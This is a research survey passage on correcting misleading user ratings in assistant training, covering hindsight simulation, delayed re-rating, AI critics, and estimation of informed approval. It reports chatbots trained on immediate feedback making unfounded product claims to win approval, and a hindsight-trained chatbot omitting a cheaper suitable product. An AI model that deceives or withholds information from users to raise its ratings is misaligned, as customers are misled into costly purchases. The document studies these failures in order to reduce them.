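The *hindsight value* replaces the user's beliefs with those of a world model, meaning a model that predicts what will happen. It gives $s$ the probability $w(s)$:

$$V_{\text{hind}}(y)=\sum_s w(s)\,U\big(s,a(y)\big)$$

An answer can raise the foresight value by leading the user to a better action or by making them more hopeful about a bad one, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

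Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and the shop's listing doesn't give the resolution of its cheapest set. A suitable purchase is worth +1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, and 30% of such sets are 8K. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the shopper expects $0.3-0.7=-0.4$ from buying and walks away, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the assistant instead claims that the set is 8K, the shopper becomes 95% confident and buys. The foresight value, which is based on the shopper's belief at the time, is then $0.95-0.05=0.9$, but the hindsight value, which is based on how such purchases turn out on average, is −0.4. Immediate ratings therefore favour the unfounded claim, even though admitting ignorance would be rated higher in hindsight.

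This works only if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said. If the world model were given the conversation and treated the assistant's claims as true, it would also put the chance of 8K at 95%, and the false answer would be preferred again. Liang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

The world model can still be wrong. If it estimated the chance at 40%, the false answer would score −0.2 and lose, but at 60% it would score +0.2 and win. The assistant can't cause such an error through what it says, but training can exploit existing errors.

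### The shopping, restaurant and course experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise customers. For shopping, the procedure was as follows:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to the chatbots of two stores. Each chatbot can see a table of its products' features, but the customer can't.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of three products or nothing.
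3. The world model supplies the result. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns only some of what happened, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer gets all the information.
4. The customer says which store gave better service.
5. The preferred conversation becomes the winner in a comparison, and the developer trains the chatbot on many such comparisons.

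For ordinary training, the researchers skipped the third step. The chatbots were two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger Meta model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the customer and the world model. The researchers used 10,000 training comparisons for each of the three kinds of advice. Generating the data took more than two days of computing, but they didn't have to recruit users or wait for them.

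They scored true utility as −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement and 0 for no purchase. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with a reward model built on immediate feedback, simulated customers' average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Because utility can't go below −1, at least 71% of those customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. When the feedback was given with partial hindsight, the average rating was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. Training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, gave similar results.

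The restaurant and course experiments, which used Llama-3-8B, had the same pattern. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while hindsight training raised true utility substantially.

Even a weak world model helped. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the much larger model. The gain in honesty also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback from the shopping task, and 0.50 after hindsight training on the same task.

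### The study of 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and one trained with partial hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

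| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared these chatbots on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between them. But people who used the first one would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

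Immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot also correlated with true utility, while immediate ratings of the other chatbot had no detectable correlation with it. This suggests that hindsight training can make immediate ratings more informative, because customers who are satisfied with an honest chatbot more often have good reason to be.

### Where simulated hindsight falls short

The participants tested the finished chatbots, but all the training feedback came from a language model. To check whether the model's judgments matched people's, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The model's choice of the better store matched the majority's in all ten, and 95% of its purchasing decisions matched theirs. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that matched the majority only three times in four would still score ten out of ten about 6% of the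 time.

The shopping task is also unusually easy to simulate, because the customer's requirement is known in advance and the product either meets it or doesn't. The bookkeeper who wants to go freelance could not list everything that will matter to her in a year. If a world model has no information about her wish to keep her evenings free, it can't show her how resigning would affect them. Liang and colleagues suggest tailoring simulations to individual users but haven't tested this.

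Long-term results are even harder to account for. Liang and colleagues prove that a hindsight judgement approaches a complete one as it covers more time, assuming that people weight later results less. If the bookkeeper values each month 10% less than the one before, a simulation of the first three months leaves out $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the total weight. A full year still leaves out 28%, and simulating further ahead requires more guesswork.

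Partial hindsight can also reward an assistant for hiding better options. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the one at $950. The customer bought it and would have learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that the other suitable model cost $180 less. Like the tenant who never heard of the dispute service, this customer could be satisfied only because the assistant had left something out. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper model, but a developer can provide such hindsight only if they know all the alternatives.

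### Returning to real users

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that collects second ratings from real use. BITE prompts people to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on topics such as travel, shopping and homework. It then checks for an email on the same topic that shares many words with the conversation. If someone asks an assistant about hotels and later opens a booking confirmation, BITE shows them the original exchange and prompts them to rate it again.

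Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 and rose in eight. Most changes in accuracy and clarity ratings were also downward.

Participants gave some of the reasons in interviews. One repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, one of whom pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another consulted several research papers after discussing a school project and then raised his rating of the answer's accuracy.

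A sample this small can show that people will rate an answer again in everyday use and that they sometimes change their minds for good reasons, but not how often users in general would do so. Two-thirds of the conversations were about homework, and one or two participants could account for many of the changes.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than 71 pairs might suggest. Clarity fell in 29 cases and rose in none. If these cases were independent, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be about one in 270 million, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues report a p-value of 0.068. They therefore appear to have tested differences between a few participants instead of treating every pair as separate evidence. Of the five qualities, only trust passed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23%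 of the time.

BITE also had no comparison group that rated the same answers again without new information. Some of the fall may have come from being asked again, since one participant said the repeated surveys made her more critical of flattering replies. An email also doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice.

Following up takes users' time and can raise privacy concerns. Participants filled in a daily survey for up to $100, and some wanted finer control over which parts of their browsing history they shared. The delay also has to suit the advice. A request for a second rating after 44 hours would have reached the traveller nearly three weeks before she discovered she needed a visa. A developer could schedule the question for the day after her flight, but many users won't answer, and the developer would have to estimate the missing ratings statistically.

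### Help from an AI critic

A developer who doesn't want to wait can give people more information before they rate. For example, an AI critic might read the bookkeeper's contract alongside the assistant's advice and point out that the advice omits her bonus.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several forms of such help at Google DeepMind. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's assistant, were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

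The study focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only the search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were not reliably more accurate than those working alone. The reasoning and verdict helped when the fact-checker was right but made raters less accurate when it was wrong.

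Showing raters the evidence alone did not have this drawback. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, raters who saw only the evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the scores were 64.0% and 61.5%. For the bookkeeper, a critic should therefore quote the clause about the bonus and let her decide what it means for the advice.

But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the full output with its verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Ordinary users may never get that much practice at checking answers.

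In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) give a more serious warning that people can do worse with a model's help when the model is wrong. They collected judgements from 416 people on questions that included checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Some people worked alone, while others saw three possible answers from a model with reasons for each. Overall, the most common answer in groups of three was correct 62.5% of the time without help and 61.7% with it. On questions that the model got wrong by itself, the figures were 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it.

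Help from a model seems to have made people's mistakes more like the model's, though the comparison was not a randomised experiment, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference. On two of the datasets, when the model's top answer was wrong and another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. They couldn't see which answer was the model's top one, so the model must have made that answer sound better.

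The danger is particularly relevant in training: if the critic shares the assistant's blind spots, raters who use its help will approve the same errors with more confidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation could lead raters to always defer to the helper, which would defeat the purpose of asking a person.

Jain and colleagues summarise research in which CriticGPT, an AI critic, outperformed individual people, and teams combining people with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. To check whether an answer contains an error, a developer may therefore do better to use a good critic directly, and to ask users about things they know better, such as what they wanted.

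### Reflection before rating

Users may also know all the facts but not have worked out what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that helps people work this out in conversation. In the first study, 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples and said whether it was behaving respectfully. The system used GPT-3.5 to guess what each person was basing their judgement on and to suggest other things they might consider. A language model then used the conversation to predict that person's verdicts on new examples.

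These predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the guided reflection. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in dilemmas where someone would be harmed. Balanced accuracy was 65% with the guided reflection and 53% without it.

The improvement may have come from reflection helping people express standards they already had, or from the system giving them new ones. Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. Participants also gave the verdicts used for testing after the conversation, so a predictor given the conversation would have had an advantage if the system had influenced them.

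Guided reflection is also slow. The conversations took about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. In the second study, participants labeled 50 examples in only 12 minutes, and a simple neural network trained on 30 labels from each person predicted their choices with 79% accuracy. The same method reached only 59% in the first study, where people's ideas of respect varied more, so collecting more labels was not always a substitute for guided reflection.

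Developers can't ask users to reflect for 16 minutes after every answer to a routine question, such as how to remove a wine stain, but a shorter version could make sense for a few important decisions. For example, the bookkeeper could say what she hoped to gain from freelancing before she rated the advice to resign. To avoid steering her, the developer should let her answer in her own words before suggesting anything.

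### Changing the question or the display

Writing a new rating question takes almost no effort. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested different wordings in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants compared the paths of a delivery vehicle across a grid. The vehicle gained points for collecting coins and reaching its destination, and lost points for each move. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another chose the path with better immediate outcomes, and a third chose the path that showed better decision-making.

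The wording had small effects. Asking about immediate outcomes made people's choices depend more on points scored along the path, but asking about decision-making had no reliable effect. Each group had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects. In a later version, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the question about decision-making again made no reliable difference. Asking which path people would prefer to start with made them judge the decisions more, although the researchers had designed that question for another purpose. A developer should therefore test a new question before relying on it.

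The information on screen mattered more. In a larger experiment with about 40 people in each group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people either the points each path had earned or how far it fell short of the best possible play. They didn't tell people to use these figures, but people's choices clearly shifted towards whichever figure they saw. The display therefore influences ratings even when everything it shows is true. If a booking assistant's rating screen shows the money saved but not the time lost, users will probably give high ratings to cheap flights with bad connections.

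A question can also direct raters' attention to later results. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters imagined that a person seeking advice about their well-being had followed it consistently for several months, then ranked four responses. This may discourage raters from rewarding comfort that won't last, but they still have to predict the result. If the assistant has made them too hopeful, their predictions will be too hopeful as well.

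### When the first judgement was better

A later rating can be a worse measure of the advice than an earlier one because the user has learned how things turned out. Suppose an assistant recommends a flight connection with a 2% chance of being missed over one with a 20% chance. A storm delays the first flight, and the user misses the second and taps thumbs down. The advice was still good, because the other connection was ten times as risky.

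With enough users, this kind of luck averages out. If people judge only by whether they caught their flight, 98% approve of the safer connection and 80% of the riskier one, so the better advice still gets the higher approval rating.

Collecting more hindsight ratings doesn't average out luck when a rare result is much worse than the common one. Suppose travellers can insure a $5,000 trip for $100, and 3% of them will have to cancel, losing the full $5,000 if they aren't insured. Going without insurance costs $150 on average, so advising people to buy it is sensible. But 97% of buyers never need it and may feel they wasted $100. If people judge only by their own result, advice to skip the insurance gets 97% approval.

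A simulation could show a rater how often each outcome occurs, for example that three in every hundred such travellers lost $5,000 and the rest saved $100, whereas a real user sees only their own result. Developers can still ask real users separately how things turned out and whether the advice was sensible given what anyone could have known at the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement, since winning a lottery is better than losing it even if buying the ticket was a poor decision. Users may not completely separate the two judgements, however. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants' revisions may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as more predictable than it was.

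Users asked again later may also misremember which response they preferred. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and explain their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly displayed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant rejected a response that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it after the swap as "specific and accurate".

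Wu's participants judged answers to other people's questions and may have cared little which one they chose. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing. People probably remember answers to their own questions better. But Wu asked for explanations right after the choice, whereas BITE's users waited nearly two days. A developer who asks for a second rating should show the user the original conversation, as BITE does, and be wary of explanations people construct afterwards for why they liked an answer.

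People may also defend advice because they acted on it. If the bookkeeper resigned on the assistant's recommendation, admitting the advice was bad means admitting she made an expensive mistake. She may decide instead that the $18,000 never mattered to her. This would fit Anthropic's finding that most Claude users who acted on false beliefs kept believing them. Before asking for a new rating, the developer can ask her whether she knew about the bonus when she resigned and whether she would have waited ten weeks for it. She may find it easier to answer those questions honestly than to say she took bad advice.

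## Estimating informed approval when users cannot be asked again

Developers can never go back to most users to ask about their ratings. Anthropic, for example, unlinks a rated conversation from the user's ID before using it, so nobody could write to the traveller after her flight. A developer would have to estimate what she would have said. The evidence can come from other people who knew the facts, from an experiment on a small sample, or from a theory of how users go wrong. Political scientists and economists worked on the same problem for voters and shoppers long before chatbots existed.

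### What similar but better-informed people think

In "Uninformed Votes" (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted if they had been fully informed. He used surveys taken after the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, in which interviewers rated how much each respondent knew about politics. He estimated how knowledge related to voting among people with similar social and demographic characteristics, then assigned each voter the estimated choice of a fully informed person with the same characteristics.

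A developer could fit the same kind of regression to ratings. Write $x$ for the recorded traits of the user and the conversation, and $k$ for the user's knowledge of the subject, from 0 (none) to 1 (expert):

$$P(\text{approve}\mid x,k)=\Phi\big((1-k)\,a\cdot x+k\,b\cdot x\big)$$

The function $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability. The coefficients $a$ describe how traits relate to approval among people who know nothing about the subject, and the coefficients $b$ do the same for experts. After estimating both, the developer can set $k=1$ to predict the approval of an expert who otherwise resembles the user.

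Bartels found that people's actual vote probabilities differed by about ten percentage points on average from what they would have been if those people were informed. Some of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Bartels later wrote in *How smart is the American voter?* that actual choices fell about halfway between informed choices and coin flips.

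In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied a similar method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 surveys. He found that opinion polls often misrepresent the mix of views in a society, partly because some groups know much less about politics than others. Knowledge is also uneven among an assistant's users, which affects how a developer should average their ratings.

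Suppose coding and personal advice each make up half of an assistant's traffic. Informed raters are 30% of coding users and 10% of advice users, and they approve of the answers at rates of 70% and 30%. Among 1,000 users, that makes 150 informed coders, of whom 105 approve, and 50 informed advice users, of whom 15 approve. Pooling them gives 120 approvals out of 200, or 60%. But three-quarters of this pool are coders, who account for only half the traffic. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives

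$$0.5\times 70\%+0.5\times 30\%=50\%$$

The 50% estimate assumes that the other users in each group would approve at the same rate as the informed users if they had the same knowledge. These other users are 70% of the coders and 90% of the advice users. If their informed approval rate were ten points higher or lower, the overall estimate would be 58% or 42%. More ratings from informed users wouldn't narrow that range.

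### When informed people differ in other ways

That assumption is often doubtful. People who know tenancy law tend to differ from other tenants in other ways too. They may be lawyers, may have fought several landlords before, or may enjoy reading contracts and dislike sloppy writing. A regression can adjust for their age and income if the developer recorded them, but not for their temperament.

In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon tried to get closer to the causal effect of information by following the same voters through a campaign. He matched people who started out alike and compared those who became better informed with those who didn't. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but he could detect no difference by election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference persisted. Sekhon explains that established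 parties, interest groups and polls give inattentive voters enough cues to vote like better-informed ones.

If Sekhon is right, much of what Bartels attributed to information in American elections may come from other differences between people. But Sekhon measured the effect of learning more during one campaign, which could be much smaller than the effect of being fully informed. Matching also balances only recorded traits.

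Sekhon adds that informed and uninformed voters can agree because they share a mistake. Likewise, if even the best-informed travellers believe that nobody needs a visa to change planes, their ratings won't reveal the error. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) quotes a far higher standard from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, under which people would also know from experience how each option turns out. No survey respondent meets that standard, so in practice "fully informed" means as informed as the most knowledgeable people in the data.

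A developer can at least check whether knowledgeable users are harsher raters. Suppose 35% of users who know tenancy law approve of the assistant's answers about deposits, compared with 75% of other tenants. On gardening, which neither group knows much about, 60% of the first group and 70% of the second approve of the answers. Ten points of the 40-point gap on deposits then probably reflect a difference in strictness, and about 30 points reflect knowledge of the law. This estimate assumes that people are equally strict on every topic, which is only roughly true.

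### Giving information at random

Randomly choosing who gets the information avoids the problem, because the two groups then differ only by chance in everything else. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, used this method to study light bulb purchases. Compact fluorescent bulbs cost more than traditional bulbs but use a quarter of the electricity and last much longer. Economists had wondered whether people who bought traditional bulbs disliked compact fluorescents or didn't know how much they would save.

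About 1,500 Americans from a nationally representative panel each had $10 to spend and made 15 choices between a fluorescent bulb and a pack of four traditional ones, at different prices. A randomly chosen group then learned that eight years of light would cost $16 with the fluorescent bulb and $56 with the traditional ones, and had to answer a question about the saving. The control group read facts about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Everyone then made 15 more choices. Allcott and Taubinsky picked one of the 30 choices at random and carried it out, so participants had a reason to choose honestly.

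The information raised the amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by an average of $2.30, compared with the control group. At equal prices, the bulb's share of choices rose by 12 points to 77%. Both effects are modest for information worth about $40 over the life of the bulb. An analyst who assumed that any informed buyer would want the cheaper light would have badly overestimated how much the information changed people's choices.

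Everyone chose both before and after receiving the information, so Allcott and Taubinsky could estimate its effect separately for people with different initial preferences and use those estimates to correct the first choices. The table shows this for people who initially preferred the traditional bulbs. A negative amount is the discount they needed to choose the fluorescent bulb.

| Initial value of the fluorescent bulb, relative to the traditional ones | Average effect of information | Corrected value |
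|---|---|---|
| −$0.50 | +$2.11 | +$1.61 |
| −$1.50 | +$2.16 | +$0.66 |
| −$2.50 | +$3.41 | +$0.91 |
| −$3.50 | +$1.77 | −$1.73 |

On average, people in the first three rows would be better off with the fluorescent bulb, although they had turned it down at equal prices. People in the last row still prefer the traditional bulbs after the correction. A subsidy of about $3 would therefore lead roughly the right buyers to switch. By this estimate, a ban on traditional bulbs would do more harm than good, largely because about 4% of people disliked fluorescent bulbs too much to be persuaded by any discount on offer.

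The correction assumes that the information removed ignorance and inattention and did nothing else. Allcott and Taubinsky call this perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. For example, participants might have felt pushed towards the fluorescent bulb. To test this, they also told some participants about the bulb's drawbacks, including its mercury content and slow warm-up, and the information had about the same effect. But the case against a ban would reverse if the true bias were about 1.7 times as large as estimated.

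In a second experiment, in the shops of a large home-improvement chain, information had no detectable effect on what people bought. Shoppers may already have seen the running costs on display, or been too distracted to absorb them. A correction measured in one setting may therefore be wrong in another.

### The same test for an assistant

A developer could run the randomised comparison from the bookkeeper example on a small share of new conversations and apply the result to old ones. As in the light bulb example, the control group should read something true but irrelevant, about as long as the missing facts, before rating the answer again.

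To correct old ratings, the developer needs to know how approval changes for users who liked the answer at first and for those who didn't. Write $u$ for the share who first tapped thumbs up, $k_+$ for the share of those users who approve once informed, and $k_-$ for the share of the other users who do. Estimated informed approval is then

$$\hat A_F=u\,k_+ +(1-u)\,k_-$$

In the bookkeeper example, approval was 85% at first and 41% once users were informed, which would fit $k_+=46\%$ and $k_-=13\%$. If the logs contain a similar answer that left out the same two facts and was liked by 75% of users, the formula gives an informed approval of about 38%.

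The developer shouldn't use those two percentages for every answer about resigning. That would lower all the scores but still rank the most popular answer first, because $k_+$ is larger than $k_-$. An answer that already explains the contract needs its own estimates. Suppose 70% of users like such an answer at first, and that 90% of those users and 20% of the rest approve when asked again with the facts. Its informed approval is then 69%, compared with 41% for the cheerful answer, even though more people liked the cheerful answer at first.

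This approach works best for omissions that recur, such as a missing deadline in answers about deposits. If a fact matters to only one user, no experiment on other people will show how much it would have changed her mind.

### Working back from a user's mistakes

Sometimes a developer has only the record of what people did. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers together what someone wants, what they believe and how they tend to go wrong. The model assumes that a person tends to choose whatever looks best given their beliefs, but that they may have false beliefs and may give too much weight to nearby temptations.

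In one of their examples, a walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because she knows she would give in. Or she may have wanted to eat at a noodle shop, not knowing that it was closed, and gone on to the café when she found out. A small calculation shows how much the second explanation depends on her beliefs. Let $n$ be the value she puts on noodles, $c$ the value of the café and $d$ the cost of the extra walk, and let $p$ be the probability she gives to the noodle shop being open. If temptation plays no part, the long route makes sense only when

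$$p\,n+(1-p)\,c-d>c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n-c>\frac{d}{p}$$

If the extra walk lowers her utility by 1 and she is 90% sure the shop is open, she must value noodles at least 1.1 more than the café. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that it's open, she must value noodles at least 10 more. If she knows the shop is closed, we can't learn anything from her walk about how much she likes noodles.

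Ratings raise the same difficulty, but the developer can often see from the conversation what the user had been told. The assistant assured the traveller that she needed no visa, and she had no other information. We can reasonably infer that she approved because she believed the assistant, not because she didn't mind missing her flight.

Allowing for systematic mistakes can reverse a conclusion about what someone prefers. Another walker ate at a doughnut shop on two trips and at the vegetarian café on one. A model that allowed only for random errors inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café and had given in to temptation when passing the shop. The researchers also showed 120 people earlier trips to the café and then asked them to explain walks like these. People rated temptation as the most plausible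 explanation.

### Why assumptions are unavoidable

The 59% depends on which mistakes Evans and colleagues allowed for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such choice is always necessary. If $R$ is what a person wants and $p$ is how she turns wants into actions, including all her errors, an observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some pattern of errors would produce that behaviour from those wants.

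The proof takes one line, which defines $p$ as the rule that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants. At least three absurd accounts fit a user's ratings perfectly. She may want nothing and tap buttons out of habit. She may want exactly the answers she rates highly and never make a mistake. Or she may hate those answers and get every rating backwards. More ratings don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation.

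Choosing the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, tends to favour the absurd ones here. Any account has to describe the user's ratings. Adding "and she wants exactly what she rates highly" takes only a few more words, while a realistic account also has to list her goals, false beliefs and biases. Reversing a realistic account, so that she has the opposite goals and makes the opposite errors, adds almost no length. This part of the argument is less formal than the proof, because the length of a description depends on the language used.

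Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must make assumptions about what people want or how they err. But they point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share many such assumptions. The assumption that travellers don't want to be turned away at check-in is enough to interpret the visa rating. Allcott and Taubinsky made a similar assumption when they treated informed choices as the better guide to what buyers valued. Such assumptions are harder to make about personal matters. A developer can safely assume that the bookkeeper would like to keep $18,000, but can't assume how much she would pay to get away from her manager.

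It might help to assume that people learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone start out choosing badly and improve with practice. They prove that the observer can recover the person's goals in some cases, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. Their assumption would suit a programmer who sees straight away whether the code runs. It suits the traveller much less, because people who never find out how an answer turned out have little to learn from, as Jones and colleagues' experiments showed.

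A developer can also make the original signal easier to interpret. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide sensibly whether to open something but stay too long on impulse, so the time they spend is a misleading measure of what they value. They can correct it by refusing tempting material, but this is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead. Adding a button that takes an extra click and brings no immediate benefit makes correction worthwhile for much less patient users. An assistant could offer one labelled "I enjoyed this, but I'd like less of it", so the developer would have less to guess about a user who chats until three in the morning. The button wouldn't help the traveller, who didn't know that anything was wrong.

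### Language models as stand-ins for users

One could give a language model the conversation and the missing facts, then ask it what the user would have said if they had known those facts. A first test of this method is whether models can predict the ratings that people actually gave. In 2025, Gooding and Grefenstette's model predicted such ratings from transcripts with moderate success.

*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of how people rated AI overviews, the summaries that search engines show above their results. The ratings, from one to five, covered 554 searches in a laboratory study and 6,589 on a commercial search engine. When a model was given only the query and the overview, its scores correlated with users' ratings at 0.23 in the laboratory and 0.35 on the search engine, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than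 chance. The correlations were higher, at 0.41 and 0.46, with the paper's own method, which also interprets what the user did next, such as clicking on a result or rewording the query, before giving a score.

That was the best of the methods they compared, but its predictions were still off by about one star on average. A correlation of 0.46 means the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

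They also found, more worryingly for anyone interested in informed approval, that four automatic measures of an overview's faithfulness to its sources had correlations of between 0.03 and 0.14 with users' ratings. The measures may be bad at finding errors, or users may be unable to see the errors. If users can't see them, even a model that predicted ratings perfectly would make predictions that don't reflect them.

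Simulating an informed user is harder than predicting a rating, because the logs contain no informed ratings to check the simulation against. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers in RLHS judged answers against a fixed requirement, but most users never state one. A model might repeat the user's first rating or present its own assessment of the answer as the user's, and either result would look plausible.

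The developer can test the model against the randomised experiment by hiding the results from it and asking it to predict second ratings for users who learned the facts and for those who didn't. In the bookkeeper's case, where the two groups' approval was 78% and 41%, a model that predicted 60% for both would get the overall average about right but miss the effect of the information.

If the model does reasonably well, the developer can combine its predictions with the real informed ratings. Let $\bar A$ be the average real informed rating in a random sample of conversations, $\bar m$ the model's average prediction for that sample and $\bar M$ its average for all conversations. A combined estimate is

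$$\hat A=\bar A+\lambda\,(\bar M-\bar m)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model's predictions get. Suppose 44% of users in the sample approve once informed, while the model predicts 52% for the sample and 50% for all conversations. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is $44 + (50 - 52) = 42\%$. If the model overpredicts approval by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels out because it affects $\bar M$ and $\bar m$ equally. The model only adjusts for how the sample happens to differ from the rest.

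The gain from this is limited. If a simulator of informed users reached the same correlation of 0.46, 1,000 real informed ratings used with the simulator and the best choice of $\lambda$ would be about as precise as 1,270 without the simulator. The developer could skip some follow-up questions but would still need to ask most of them.

Such estimates are also much more reliable for averages than for individuals. A simulator may correctly predict that most people would withdraw their approval of the cheerful answer after reading the contract, but it can't determine whether this bookkeeper would have been one of them, since she may hate her job enough to give up $18,000.

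## Discounting ratings in training and checking the result

After estimating informed approval, a developer still has to decide whether to keep each original rating at face value, down-weight it, correct its label, or discard it.

Whether to keep, correct or discard a rating depends on what the developer knows. A user who taps thumbs down because the assistant lectured her about drinking wine knows everything relevant to that complaint, so the developer should keep her rating. If the assistant reported cancelling a subscription that is still running, the developer can change the user's rating from 1 to 0. A corrected label can also be a fraction, because the cross-entropy loss accepts any number between 0 and 1. In the bookkeeper example, a thumbs up for the cheerful answer would become 0.46 and a thumbs down 0.13, the estimated chances that such users would approve once informed. Discarding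 makes sense when a reaction wasn't a judgment of the answer, such as a heart that only meant goodbye.

Down-weighting is tempting when the developer suspects a problem but hasn't measured it. On its own, it often achieves nothing.

### Why half the weight can give the same score

If a share $q$ of the users who rate an answer approve of it, the reward model's score for that answer approaches $q$. Multiplying the weight of all these ratings by $c$ multiplies their total loss by $c$ at every possible score, so the loss is still lowest at $q$. For example, the score of an answer with 80% approval approaches 0.8 whether its ratings get full or half weight.

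The weight matters only when other evidence pulls the score elsewhere. Say the developer also has $m$ ratings from informed users, of whom a share $a$ approve. The best-fitting score is then

$$\hat p=\frac{c\,n\,q+m\,a}{c\,n+m}$$

If 1,000 ordinary ratings average 80% and 50 informed ratings average 35%, giving the ordinary ratings full weight produces a combined score of 78%. Half weight lowers the score only to 76%, because the ordinary ratings together still count for ten times as much as the informed ones. The score is 65% at a tenth of the weight and 35% at zero.

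If there are no informed ratings, the reward model generalises from similar answers. It may have learned from thousands of other conversations that users like confident encouragement. Discarding every rating of the cheerful answer could then barely change its score.

Counting each thumbs up at half weight and each thumbs down at full weight lowers an approval score of 80% to 67%. But if a developer does this for every answer, it halves each answer's odds of approval and the ranking stays the same. An answer with 60% approval drops to 43%, so it still ranks lower. To change which answer ranks first, the developer has to discount approval more heavily for the answers that users overrate.

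In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, collected conversations between the company's software engineers and a coding assistant. The team used a language model to label each of the engineers' reactions as positive, neutral or negative. It then trained a model to imitate the assistant's side of the conversations, giving less weight to work the engineers had rejected, and compared several weights.

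| Weight on rejected work | Average score on three coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (keep) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (discard) | 37.2% |

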